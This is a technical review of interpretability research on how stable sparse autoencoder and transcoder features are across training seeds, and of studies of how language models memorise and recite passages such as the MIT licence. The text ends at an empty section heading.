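Researchers can also overestimate stability if their dictionaries start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection did, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a feature would return with a different seed. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to make features more consistent, to a shared starting point. Their own method makes the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors equal to one. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this made features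 more similar across seeds without adding a setting to tune.

### Averaging the similarity of matched features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a single score for the agreement between two dictionaries. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

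Here aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder vectors from the two dictionaries, n is the number of features in each, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing the features one to one. A score of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same vectors, apart from their order, length and sign.

Suppose two training runs each produce three features, with these invented similarities:

| First run | Second run: feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
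|---|---|---|---|
| verb lists | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| legal text | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| licence phrase | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The legal-text and licence-phrase features are both most similar to feature 2, but only one of them can be matched to it. Matching the legal-text feature to feature 2 leaves feature 3 for the licence-phrase feature, and the total is 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.05. Matching the licence-phrase feature to feature 2 instead gives 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 2.20, the highest possible total. The PW-MCC is therefore 2.20/3, or about 0.73.

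With a cut-off of 0.7, however, only the verb-list feature has a match. The average can be fairly high even when the feature we care about has not returned.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of the same Pythia model. They tried several settings for each of seven types of SAE and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so an SAE tuned for something other than consistency may score lower. The figure is compatible with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because they counted matches above a threshold, required the encoders to agree too, and used a dictionary twice as large on a different part of the model.

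The two studies disagree about which architecture is more stable. Song and colleagues found that TopK and the closely related BatchTopK had the highest consistency, and that standard ReLU SAEs scored lower because more of their features were rarely active and matched poorly. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Choosing TopK therefore does not guarantee that a particular feature will return.

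Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to learn consistent features when retrained. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the training data is varied enough, and no two sets of k active features can produce the same output, then the dictionary is unique apart from order and scale. Dictionaries for language models leave reconstruction errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. In an artificial dataset with 80 true directions, SAEs with 160 features scored 0.95 for matching the true directions but only 0.77 for matching each other. The SAEs had room for several acceptable versions of the same direction, and the versions they learned differed between runs.

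Features that fire more often also return more consistently. In the TopK SAE for Pythia, matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. A datapoint feature for a licence with 5,000 copies per billion tokens would fire about five times per million if it responded to one token in each copy. Features in that range had an average similarity of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some returned almost exactly and others hardly at all.

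Even a feature that returns every time may not describe the model correctly, and Song and colleagues warn that consistency is not a substitute for faithfulness. They also used the same training text each time and varied only the randomness of training. If repeated copies of a licence cause the dictionary to learn a datapoint feature, retraining on the same copies could produce it again.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

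A feature can fail to return because the new dictionary lacks the information it represented or divides that information differently among its features.

For an invented example of the second case, suppose that at one token of a licence an MLP writes u + v + w, where u, v and w are three directions at right angles, each of length 1. One dictionary has a feature for each. A second dictionary has these three instead:

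p = (2u + 2v − w)/3

q = (2u − v + 2w)/3

r = (−u + 2v + 2w)/3

The vectors p, q and r are also at right angles to each other and have length 1, and p + q + r equals u + v + w. Both dictionaries therefore reconstruct the output perfectly with three active features. Yet no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a comparison at the usual cut-off of 0.7 would find no matches. The dictionaries do share a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of u, v and w.

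In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and different starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

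The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the descriptions of stable features but only 4.1% of those of unstable ones. This is weak evidence that a feature for a licence phrase would return on retraining, although a description that mentions a phrase may cover many different texts.

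Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the unstable features occupy. The main directions from one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for its own. In an artificial dataset where 20 true features lay in a single plane, SAEs failed to recover these features consistently but recovered features outside the plane almost every time. These results support the explanation that different runs divide a shared subspace differently, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature.

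By their measure, the reproducible subspace occupied by the unstable features has about 60% as many dimensions as the layer, which is too large to single out one passage. A useful claim about a licence would need a much smaller subspace, and their results don't show whether one would be reproducible.

Some architectures had far fewer unstable features. In a ReLU SAE with about 62 active features, only 0.3% were unstable, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with 64, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83.3% against 89.2%). Training for ten billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

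Checking whether features return with a new seed helps to detect those that reflect the text rather than the model. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks can have readable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the feature descriptions could again score well, but few of the features returned with a new seed. Text statistics alone therefore seem to produce few stable features. This experiment used ordinary text, though, so a licence with thousands of copies could be an exception.

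### Similar performance, different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary's features can still be changing when it reconstructs activations well, which is when researchers often stop training. They trained SAEs for three language models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, and sometimes scored better on tests of how interpretable or useful the features were.

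For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, however, only 2% of the features from the five-million-token run strictly matched a feature from the full run, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28% and 47%. These figures use Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match.

Many of the remaining features had a recognisable partner that wasn't a close match. Even at five million tokens, comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave the same partner for 67% of features in the first type. Partners can differ in meaning. In one matched pair from the ReLU SAEs, the feature from the five-million-token run responded to words about medicine, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

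These figures don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the comparison lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Two SAEs trained on that much data might also have disagreed on many features. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. If the runs shared their starting weights, new seeds could lower the overlap further.

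The choice of text also matters. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum study, cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs depend heavily on their training dataset. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random sample of activations with one chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample contained more activations of unusually large magnitude. Its features were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons, but its reconstructions were worse.

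Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which SAE features were more stable across seeds when the SAEs were trained on text generated by the model itself. In a study of recall, using such text would also change how often the passage being studied appears in the SAE's training data. A licence that is common on the web but that the model seldom writes unprompted would become rare in that data, so its feature could disappear even if the model had memorised the licence.

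### Neurons as a dictionary that needs no training

A model's own neurons can also serve as a dictionary. Each neuron takes the MLP's input and adds a vector in a fixed direction to the MLP's output. The output is exactly the sum of these vectors, plus a constant in some models, so the MLP needs no error node. There is also no seed or dictionary size to choose, and each neuron has the same number for everyone who studies the model. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic and that explaining anything requires too many of them.

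Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the second part of this objection on Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts required a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct form, then kept only a selected set of neurons and fixed all others at their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of the selected circuit is

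(m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and holding those neurons fixed instead removed nearly all of the preference. These neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because many of them measured neurons at the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons have already been added together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate method for estimating which neurons matter. It freezes the nonlinear steps at their values for the prompt, much as an attribution graph does.

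They then repeated a case that other researchers had studied with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons whose influence on the answer passed a threshold. They selected 23 of these by hand, based on automatic descriptions, and sorted them into six groups that correspond to those in the transcoder study: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

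The researchers already knew which groups to look for and set aside more than 90% of the neurons, which makes the match less surprising. The interventions are stronger evidence. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

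Llama therefore seems to use an intermediate step for Texas that is visible without a learned dictionary. But this example involves recalling a fact rather than verbatim text, and the transcoder study used a different model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

If neurons work this well, some of the features in a learned dictionary may be copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 published per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but they fired much more often than other features and made up around half of all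 activations in late layers. Neuron features were nearly absent from the early layers of the two models they examined layer by layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. The table shows what share of each kind of feature returned with the second seed, calculated from the counts they report.

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that returned | Other features that returned |
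|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

When we weight features by how often they are active, only 8% of the other features return in the smallest dictionary and 4% in the largest, so features that never fire don't explain the low figures in the last column.

The starting weights help explain this. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the trained encoders of neuron features were almost unrelated to their random starting directions. The encoders of the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, so much of their direction came from the random initialisation. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved further from their starting directions, so the problem may be less severe.

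The proportion of neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is initialised. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The resulting transcoder trained faster and reached the same loss, so two very different dictionaries could both give good reconstruction.

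If the pattern holds for the two explanations of the MIT licence, the per-layer transcoder's verb features are more likely to return with a new seed than the features in the cross-layer transcoder's graph. The verb features are in layers 22 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and neuron features are most common in late layers. The cross-layer transcoder's graph relies on features in layers 0 and 1, where neuron features are rare. In a preliminary test on cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The prediction remains a guess until someone retrains both dictionaries.

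### What learned dictionaries may still add

Defenders of learned dictionaries can reply that a stability test unfairly favours neurons. The neurons are fixed in the model's weights, so every training run can learn the same ones. The return of neuron features shows that transcoders can find neurons, but the model may still compute with combinations of them. If it does, a dictionary could represent a real combination in a different form each time it is trained, as the p, q and r example shows.

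Other stable features match no neuron. In the largest transcoder, they made up slightly more than half of the 22,000 features that returned. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what these features represent.

Learned features can also be easier to interpret than single neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but less interpretable across the full range. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

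The reply is strongest for memorised text, because a recited passage consists of specific phrases. Transcoders have features for many common two-word phrases that no single neuron detects. It is unclear whether the model itself uses such features, but if it does, an analyst who looked only at single neurons could miss them.

One result suggests that transcoders capture some structure the model doesn't need. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with only their most active neurons, followed by a learned linear correction. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based replacement did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. But attribution graphs built from neurons scored lower than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders on the share of influence that passes through features. Neurons are therefore a serious alternative to transcoders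 for late layers, but the choice between the two is still open for phrase-specific features in earlier layers.

### What a claim about memorisation should name

A statement such as "feature 3829 stores the licence" depends on a unit that may not exist after retraining. The invented directions show how this could lead two careful researchers to opposite conclusions. Suppose that w is the part specific to the licence, while u and v are general. With the first dictionary, removing the feature for w leaves u + v, so the licence-specific part is gone. With the second, removing p leaves

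q + r = (u + v + 4w)/3

The licence-specific part has grown from 1 to 1.33. A researcher who removed p would see the general parts shrink and might conclude that the recitation depends on grammar. Removing all three features gives zero with either dictionary, so a claim about the subspace would hold in both cases, but it would be less precise because it doesn't separate the licence from the grammar. The claim would be informative only if the subspace were small and mattered much more for the licence than for similar text the model has not memorised.

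A claim about a set of neurons is easier to check than one about dictionary features, because anyone with the model can find the same neurons without training anything. But a neuron that helps the model recite the licence may also respond to other texts, and removing it would then affect the model's output on those.

A measured effect depends even less on whether a feature returns. Subtracting one of the verb features' directions made Gemma write " selling" instead of " sell" in the licence. Anyone with the numbers for that direction can repeat the experiment, even if no other dictionary contains the feature. If the feature did not return with a new seed, that could cast doubt on the explanation that the model has a distinct unit for lists of present-tense verbs.

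Researchers could resolve part of this uncertainty for the verb features by comparing each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the neurons in layers 22 and 25, which requires only the published weights. If each feature closely matches a neuron, the claim about verb lists no longer depends on the transcoder, and researchers can test it on the neurons directly. If not, training the same transcoder with another seed would show whether the features return.

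## What feature circuits leave out, and what studies without a dictionary find

Even a feature that appears in every dictionary describes only the part of the model that the dictionary covers. Transcoder graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, and they put everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct into error nodes. Part of a memory could be in those attention patterns or in the error nodes. Other researchers study recall without a dictionary by examining attention weights, whole heads and MLPs, or the model's parameters.

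### Why a head looks back

An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token to compute attention weights. It then copies information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. An attribution graph computed with the attention weights frozen covers only the copying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at " or" in the MIT licence a head gives 80% of its attention to " distribute", and that full attention to this token would add 5 points to the score of " sell". The graph shows a contribution of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Suppose also that most of this attention depends on a "software licence" feature at " or", which shapes the head's query. Without this feature, the attention would fall to 10% and the contribution to 0.5 points. The graph has no edge for this effect, so it omits 3.5 points of the drop in the score of " sell" that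 removing the feature would cause.

An analyst would see one verb in a list promoting another and describe a general circuit. That description would omit where the head attends, which is the part specific to the licence. The model may therefore have memorised where to attend even when the graph is full of general features.

How much this matters depends on whether models store passages in their attention heads. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text with new passages inserted. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, a version in which they trained only the MLP weights memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, around 80% of what the model memorised when they trained all the weights. At one in 50,000, neither training only the MLPs nor training only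 the heads was enough to memorise a passage.

For a frequently repeated passage, attention heads that learned from ordinary text can apparently do most of what recall requires. But even if a head's weights are frozen during training, its attention pattern can change, because heads in later layers read the output of MLPs that did change. An MLP could therefore store part of a passage by changing where a later head attends. A transcoder graph would not show this either.

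Dentan and colleagues trained networks that identified 89% of the recalled passages from attention weights alone. This is only a correlation, since recalled passages may also differ from other text in wording or layout. Still, attention patterns, which a transcoder graph takes as given, contain enough information to separate most recalled passages from the rest.

### What the error nodes carry

Error nodes make any graph match the model's output, so removing them is a better test of the features. Marks and colleagues did this with sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features and each SAE's error. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well it could perform. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

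One plausible reason is that the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so its errors can accumulate. If the SAE at each of 26 layers kept 97% of what a task needs, and the losses multiplied, 45% would be left. The circuits were for tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, so we can't infer from them how much recitation depends on error nodes.

A small error can also have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers exchanged parts of the vectors that represent two concepts. Exchanging a part with 6 to 7% of the variance moved the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the rest. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If the result holds more widely, an error node that looks negligible could contain the direction that determines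 whether the model outputs " sell" or " selling".

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. Engels and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, found that large SAEs tend to have their biggest errors on the same tokens as small SAEs. The researchers could also predict the size of an error from the activation alone, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, so the errors are systematic. If recited tokens are among those with the biggest errors, they may remain so as the dictionary grows.

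It is unclear how well CLTs handle memorised sequences. The most direct evidence is a forum comment in which Lange and colleagues said, without explanation, that CLTs fail on them. This is surprising, because Dooms and Wilhelm found that SAEs reconstruct common phrases better than rare ones. Perhaps CLTs handle the most copied passages well and fail on those that appeared often enough in the language model's training data to be memorised but rarely in the CLT's. Small errors also add up, so a replacement model that chose the right token 98% of the time, independently at each step, would complete a 32-token suffix correctly only about half the time.

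If a CLT can't reproduce a passage by itself, the features in its attribution graph may explain only the ordinary part of the prediction and leave the memorised part in the error nodes. Graphs are often incomplete even on prompts unrelated to memorisation. Shi and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the researchers judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

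### How much of a recited passage depends on memory

Without a dictionary, researchers can still study what a model would have written if it had never been trained on a passage. Huang and colleagues did this by continuing to train pairs of models from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same text. They added a set of new passages, at a chosen frequency, to the training data of the treatment model but not the control model. The passages came from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with that data by more than 50 characters.

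The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment model had memorised, so predicting these tokens requires no memory of the passage. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, which follows passages through the training of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 10,000 steps, the model's top prediction was correct for over 80% of the tokens in passages that it recites at the end of training, and for a little over half that share in comparison passages that it never learned to recite.

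Huang and colleagues also tested which memorised tokens depend on the prefix. They replaced the activations at one prefix token and one layer with activations from random text, then checked whether the model still produced the memorised token. Fewer tokens depended on the prefix later in the recitation. Many of the tokens that didn't depend on the prefix depended on nearby structure, as when a closing bracket depends on the opening one or an object on its verb.

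The test may miss some dependence on the prefix because it changes only one location at a time. If two words in the prefix can each identify the passage, replacing only one of them has no effect. The test is still evidence against the simplest kind of lookup, in which the prefix produces one signal that retrieves the entire text.

Reproducing rare passages may depend even less on memory. Huang and colleagues examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduces although they seem to occur very rarely in its training data. Of these, 54% follow a template, 21% are variants of other text, 17% continue a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combine common patterns. Some have near-copies in the training data that an exact search misses. Others aren't memorised, since a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the text can already produce them. When the researchers showed the same model a new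 passage once, in a batch of 128 examples, it memorised only about 12 tokens of it. Pythia's original training used larger batches, which would reduce this number.

### Memories that use general circuits

Even if a token depends on memory, the model may produce it with the same components that it uses for other text. To measure this, Huang and colleagues moved activations from the treatment model into the control model, one layer at a time. For an MLP they compared three conditions, in each of which p is the share of memorised tokens that the control model then produces:

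- p(none): the control model receives the treatment model's activations around the MLP, but its own MLP reads its usual input
- p(in): its own MLP also reads the treatment model's input
- p(out): it receives the output of the treatment model's MLP directly

The share of the effect that the control model's own MLP can provide is

R = (p(in) − p(none)) / (p(out) − p(none))

For example, if the three values were 10%, 34% and 50%, R would be 0.6, meaning that an MLP that had never seen the passage would be doing 60% of what the treatment model's MLP does.

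R was above 0.5 in most layers for both MLPs and attention, but fell to about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and in the attention of layers 1 and 4. These early components differ most between the two models and probably store much of what is specific to the passages. R applies only to the next token. The chance of making the control model recite four memorised tokens in a row was close to zero, whichever layer the researchers chose.

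A model may even use general circuits when they lead to the wrong answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and gave 5% of the training sums a random wrong total, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They studied memorised answers rather than verbatim text, but an advantage of addition is that we know what the general circuit should compute.

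The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never been trained on their correct totals. It started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and it continued to compute the correct ones. In the third of its four layers, the activations indicated the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, they indicated the memorised digit almost every time.

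In a second task, a model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require first identifying the mentor, Drew. Again, some training answers were wrong. Erasing Drew from the model's activations made a memorised wrong answer less likely, even though recalling that answer shouldn't require identifying Drew. The drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions. The circuit for memorised answers contained nearly all of the circuit for new questions and was about twice as large, so the model reused the general steps but also needed many additional connections.

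Du and colleagues then examined how single neurons in the addition model changed. One neuron fired strongly for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the correct total is 7564. On this sum, the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, but its general pattern on other sums stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the MLP activations from before memorisation, the model lost most of the memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

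This resembles the PLT's explanation of the MIT licence, in which general circuits always run and a small memorised part adjusts their output. The resemblance is limited because memory contradicts the rule in the arithmetic task, but usually agrees with grammar in recited prose. The model therefore has less to correct in prose, and the contributions of memory and grammar are harder to separate.

Du and colleagues found that ablating important attention heads generally harmed memorised answers less than it harmed general reasoning. They conclude that their models don't use a lookup, which they reason should fail if one of its inputs is missing. This result excludes only strict lookups, because a datapoint feature with a low threshold can still fire when an input is missing. Olah's feature has three inputs and a threshold of 2, so it would stop firing if one were missing. With a threshold of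 1, its activation would only fall from 2 to 1, and half of the effect would remain. A passage-specific unit like this could therefore be mistaken for distributed storage.

### Lower layers or upper layers

Researchers disagree about where recall happens, even in studies that don't use a feature dictionary. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) summarises earlier work by Stoehr and colleagues (2024) on GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Stoehr and colleagues found larger gradients in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs, and identified one attention head in layer 1 that attends to rare tokens and plays an important role in recall. A rare token can help identify a passage because few other texts contain it.

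Dentan and colleagues checked the dataset behind this result and found that 54% of the samples were code. Code has strict syntax, so a model can often guess how it continues. In Pythia 12B, they report signs of guessing in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6 of 36. Attention there often ran in diagonal lines from the suffix to the prefix, which is what a repeated pattern produces. The short-range attention typical of recall peaked in the last layer. The middle layers mattered most for recognising text that the model had not memorised.

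Code can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive sequences and still found memorisation mostly in the lower layers. They measured how a training update changes the model's loss on a passage x:

change in loss = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u)

Here u is the update subtracted from the parameters, and Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step. The first factor is how sensitive the loss on the passage is to changes in the parameters, the second is the size of the update, and the cosine is how closely the gradient and the update align. Calculating each factor for every layer shows where the model learns or forgets the passage.

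Eichin and colleagues compared 32 passages in each of four groups. They measured how well an update from a passage aligned with that same passage. This self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for recited passages with at most five, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not recite. For both recited groups, it was highest in the lower layers and in the MLPs. Updates from other text tended to erase the often-copied passages, again mainly in the lower layers, but had little effect on the rarely copied ones. They suggest that this erasure is why the often-copied passages need so many repetitions.

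Eichin and colleagues take the rarely copied passages to be real memories, whereas Huang and colleagues and Dentan and colleagues doubt that such memories are a separate phenomenon. The two views may be partly compatible, because a passage with many near-copies, or one that the model can mostly predict anyway, would also need little repetition to stay memorised. Eichin and colleagues removed obvious repetition but counted only exact copies. The original optimiser states were not available, so they simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, and their figures are estimates of what a repetition would have done.

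Eichin and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by zeroing the parameters that most strongly influenced the memorised passages, excluding the input embeddings. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 0.002% of parameters was enough to stop all the recitations, and it raised the average loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1. In models up to this size, disabling a single attention head could also stop the recitations. This seems to support Stoehr and colleagues' account, in which one early head has a special role.

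But the two measurements in this experiment differ in how sensitive they are to small changes. A recitation counts as stopped if any one of its 32 tokens changes, whereas the average loss hardly changes. If an ablation changed 5% of top predictions at random, about four in five recitations would fail. Eichin and colleagues encountered this sensitivity when they repeated the test on sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised. Between 10 and 20% of them failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

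The conflict over layers also arises partly because the methods measure different things. Dentan and colleagues show where attention differs during recall, and Eichin and colleagues show where training changes the parameters that matter for the passage. A model could recognise a passage in its lower layers and still depend on short-range attention near the output to write it. If so, an early feature in a CLT graph and a late feature in a PLT graph could both be real parts of the same recitation.

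### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy and colleagues studied whether a model uses different circuits to start a recitation than to continue one. Their circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in GPT-Neo 125M, which has about 32,500 such connections. They took 4,047 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data. The model reproduces the last 50 tokens of each passage exactly when given the first 50 as a prefix. They shortened each prefix until the model's output diverged from the memorised text.

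The researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts to estimate which connections account for the difference in output. To study how a recitation starts, they used a shortened prefix of the memorised passage, after which the model ranks a different word slightly above the memorised one. They paired it with a similar sentence from outside the memorised set, after which the model predicts the token that comes next in the memorised passage. In one example, the prefix describes a South Korean fencer, and the model continues with "who" where the memorised text has a full stop. The contrasting sentence describes a South Korean sprinter, and there the model predicts a full stop.

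To study how the model continues a recitation, the researchers used the same shortened prefix in both prompts, then added the memorised next token to one and the model's own preferred token to the other. They looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the difference in output, and found one with 141 connections for starting a recitation and one with 14 for continuing it.

The starting circuit also worked for continuing. Replacing its activations with those from the off-path prompt reduced the share of correctly predicted memorised tokens from 97% to about 13%, as much as replacing the whole network's activations did. In the other direction, the 14-connection circuit reproduced 41% of the effect, and the largest continuing circuit, with 141 connections, reproduced 73%. Lasy and colleagues conclude that continuing uses different mechanisms from the initial decision, but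 they doubt that 14 connections can be the complete mechanism.

The circuits found on Wikipedia text could also stop recitation of other kinds of text. The 14-connection circuit reduced correct memorised tokens from 77.6% to 10.2% on code, from 86.4% to 20.5% on emails and from 90.5% to 4.5% on web pages. Restoring a recitation worked much less well. On web pages, the share of correct tokens rose from 5.2% to 23.8% according to the main text, or to 8.2% according to the appendix. The intact recitation had 90.5%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the circuit may stop recitation simply by promoting other tokens, and that recitation starts in different ways in different kinds of text.

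### Choices that remain without a dictionary

The fencer example shows how much the result depends on the contrasting prompt. The model doesn't recite at either prompt, because one departs from the memorised text and the other isn't memorised. They differ in whether a short biography continues with "who" or ends with a full stop. The 141 connections could therefore belong to a general circuit for ending sentences, which the model would need for many texts besides the memorised one. A contrast with the full prefix, where the model does recite, would test the start of recitation more directly.

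The circuits also depended on how the researchers replaced activations. They performed poorly when the replacements were zeros or averages instead of activations from the contrasting prompts. Lasy and colleagues point out that zeros and averages can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, so the failure doesn't prove the circuits wrong. But it does mean that a claim about "the circuit that starts recitation" is a claim about particular pairs of prompts.

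The size of the circuit depended on the measure of success. The circuit needed 141 connections when the measure was the difference in score between the memorised token and the model's preferred one. With the same ranking of connections, it needed 3,769, or 11.6% of the network, when the measure was the memorised token's score alone. A reader might therefore describe a compact memory switch or distributed storage, depending on which figure they saw.

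Finally, whole heads and MLPs are too coarse to distinguish lookup from reuse. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so the same connection from it could carry a stored phrase, a grammatical pattern or both. Overlapping circuits therefore don't prove that the model performs the same computation in both cases. Arora and colleagues built circuits from single neurons for other tasks. Such circuits would be more precise and still need no dictionary, though it can be hard to tell what a single neuron does.

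### Which texts favour lookup, and which favour reuse

For templates, code and number sequences, the evidence mostly supports reuse. We should therefore expect a graph with general features, and a lookup-like graph would be a reason to suspect the dictionary.

To recall ordinary prose that has many copies in the training data, a model seems to need both general circuits and changes learned from the passage itself. The control model, which hasn't seen the passage, can already predict some tokens, and its components can supply much of what is needed to predict others. But a few early components differ clearly between models that have and have not seen the passage. These results rule out a lookup that bypasses general circuits altogether, but the early layers could still contain passage-specific features, so the CLT's explanation of the MIT licence could be partly right.

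Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of passages to test how models memorise text without structure, which should come closest to a pure lookup because grammar can't help to predict it. Their models could memorise shuffled text, but usually less of it than of the original. After a single exposure at the largest batch size, Pythia 6.9B memorised about 5 tokens of shuffled text, compared with 12 of normal text. Shuffled text contains many unusual token combinations that could identify it, so a model that relied on recognising such combinations should have memorised at least as much shuffled text as normal text. Memorised tokens in passages with no clear structure also depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens.

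Shuffled passages would therefore be a useful test for dictionaries. If a CLT produced similar lookup-like graphs for a shuffled passage and a licence, even though the model uses grammar to recall only the licence, the graphs would reflect the CLT more than how the model recalls either text.

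## What it shows when steering a feature stops the recitation

The obvious way to test an attribution graph of a recitation is to change one of its features in the real model. If the model then stops reciting, that does not by itself show that the feature stored the passage. Two studies stopped language models from reciting by changing their activations, but only one used a feature dictionary, and it picked the features at random.

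### Random features that stop Gemma from reciting

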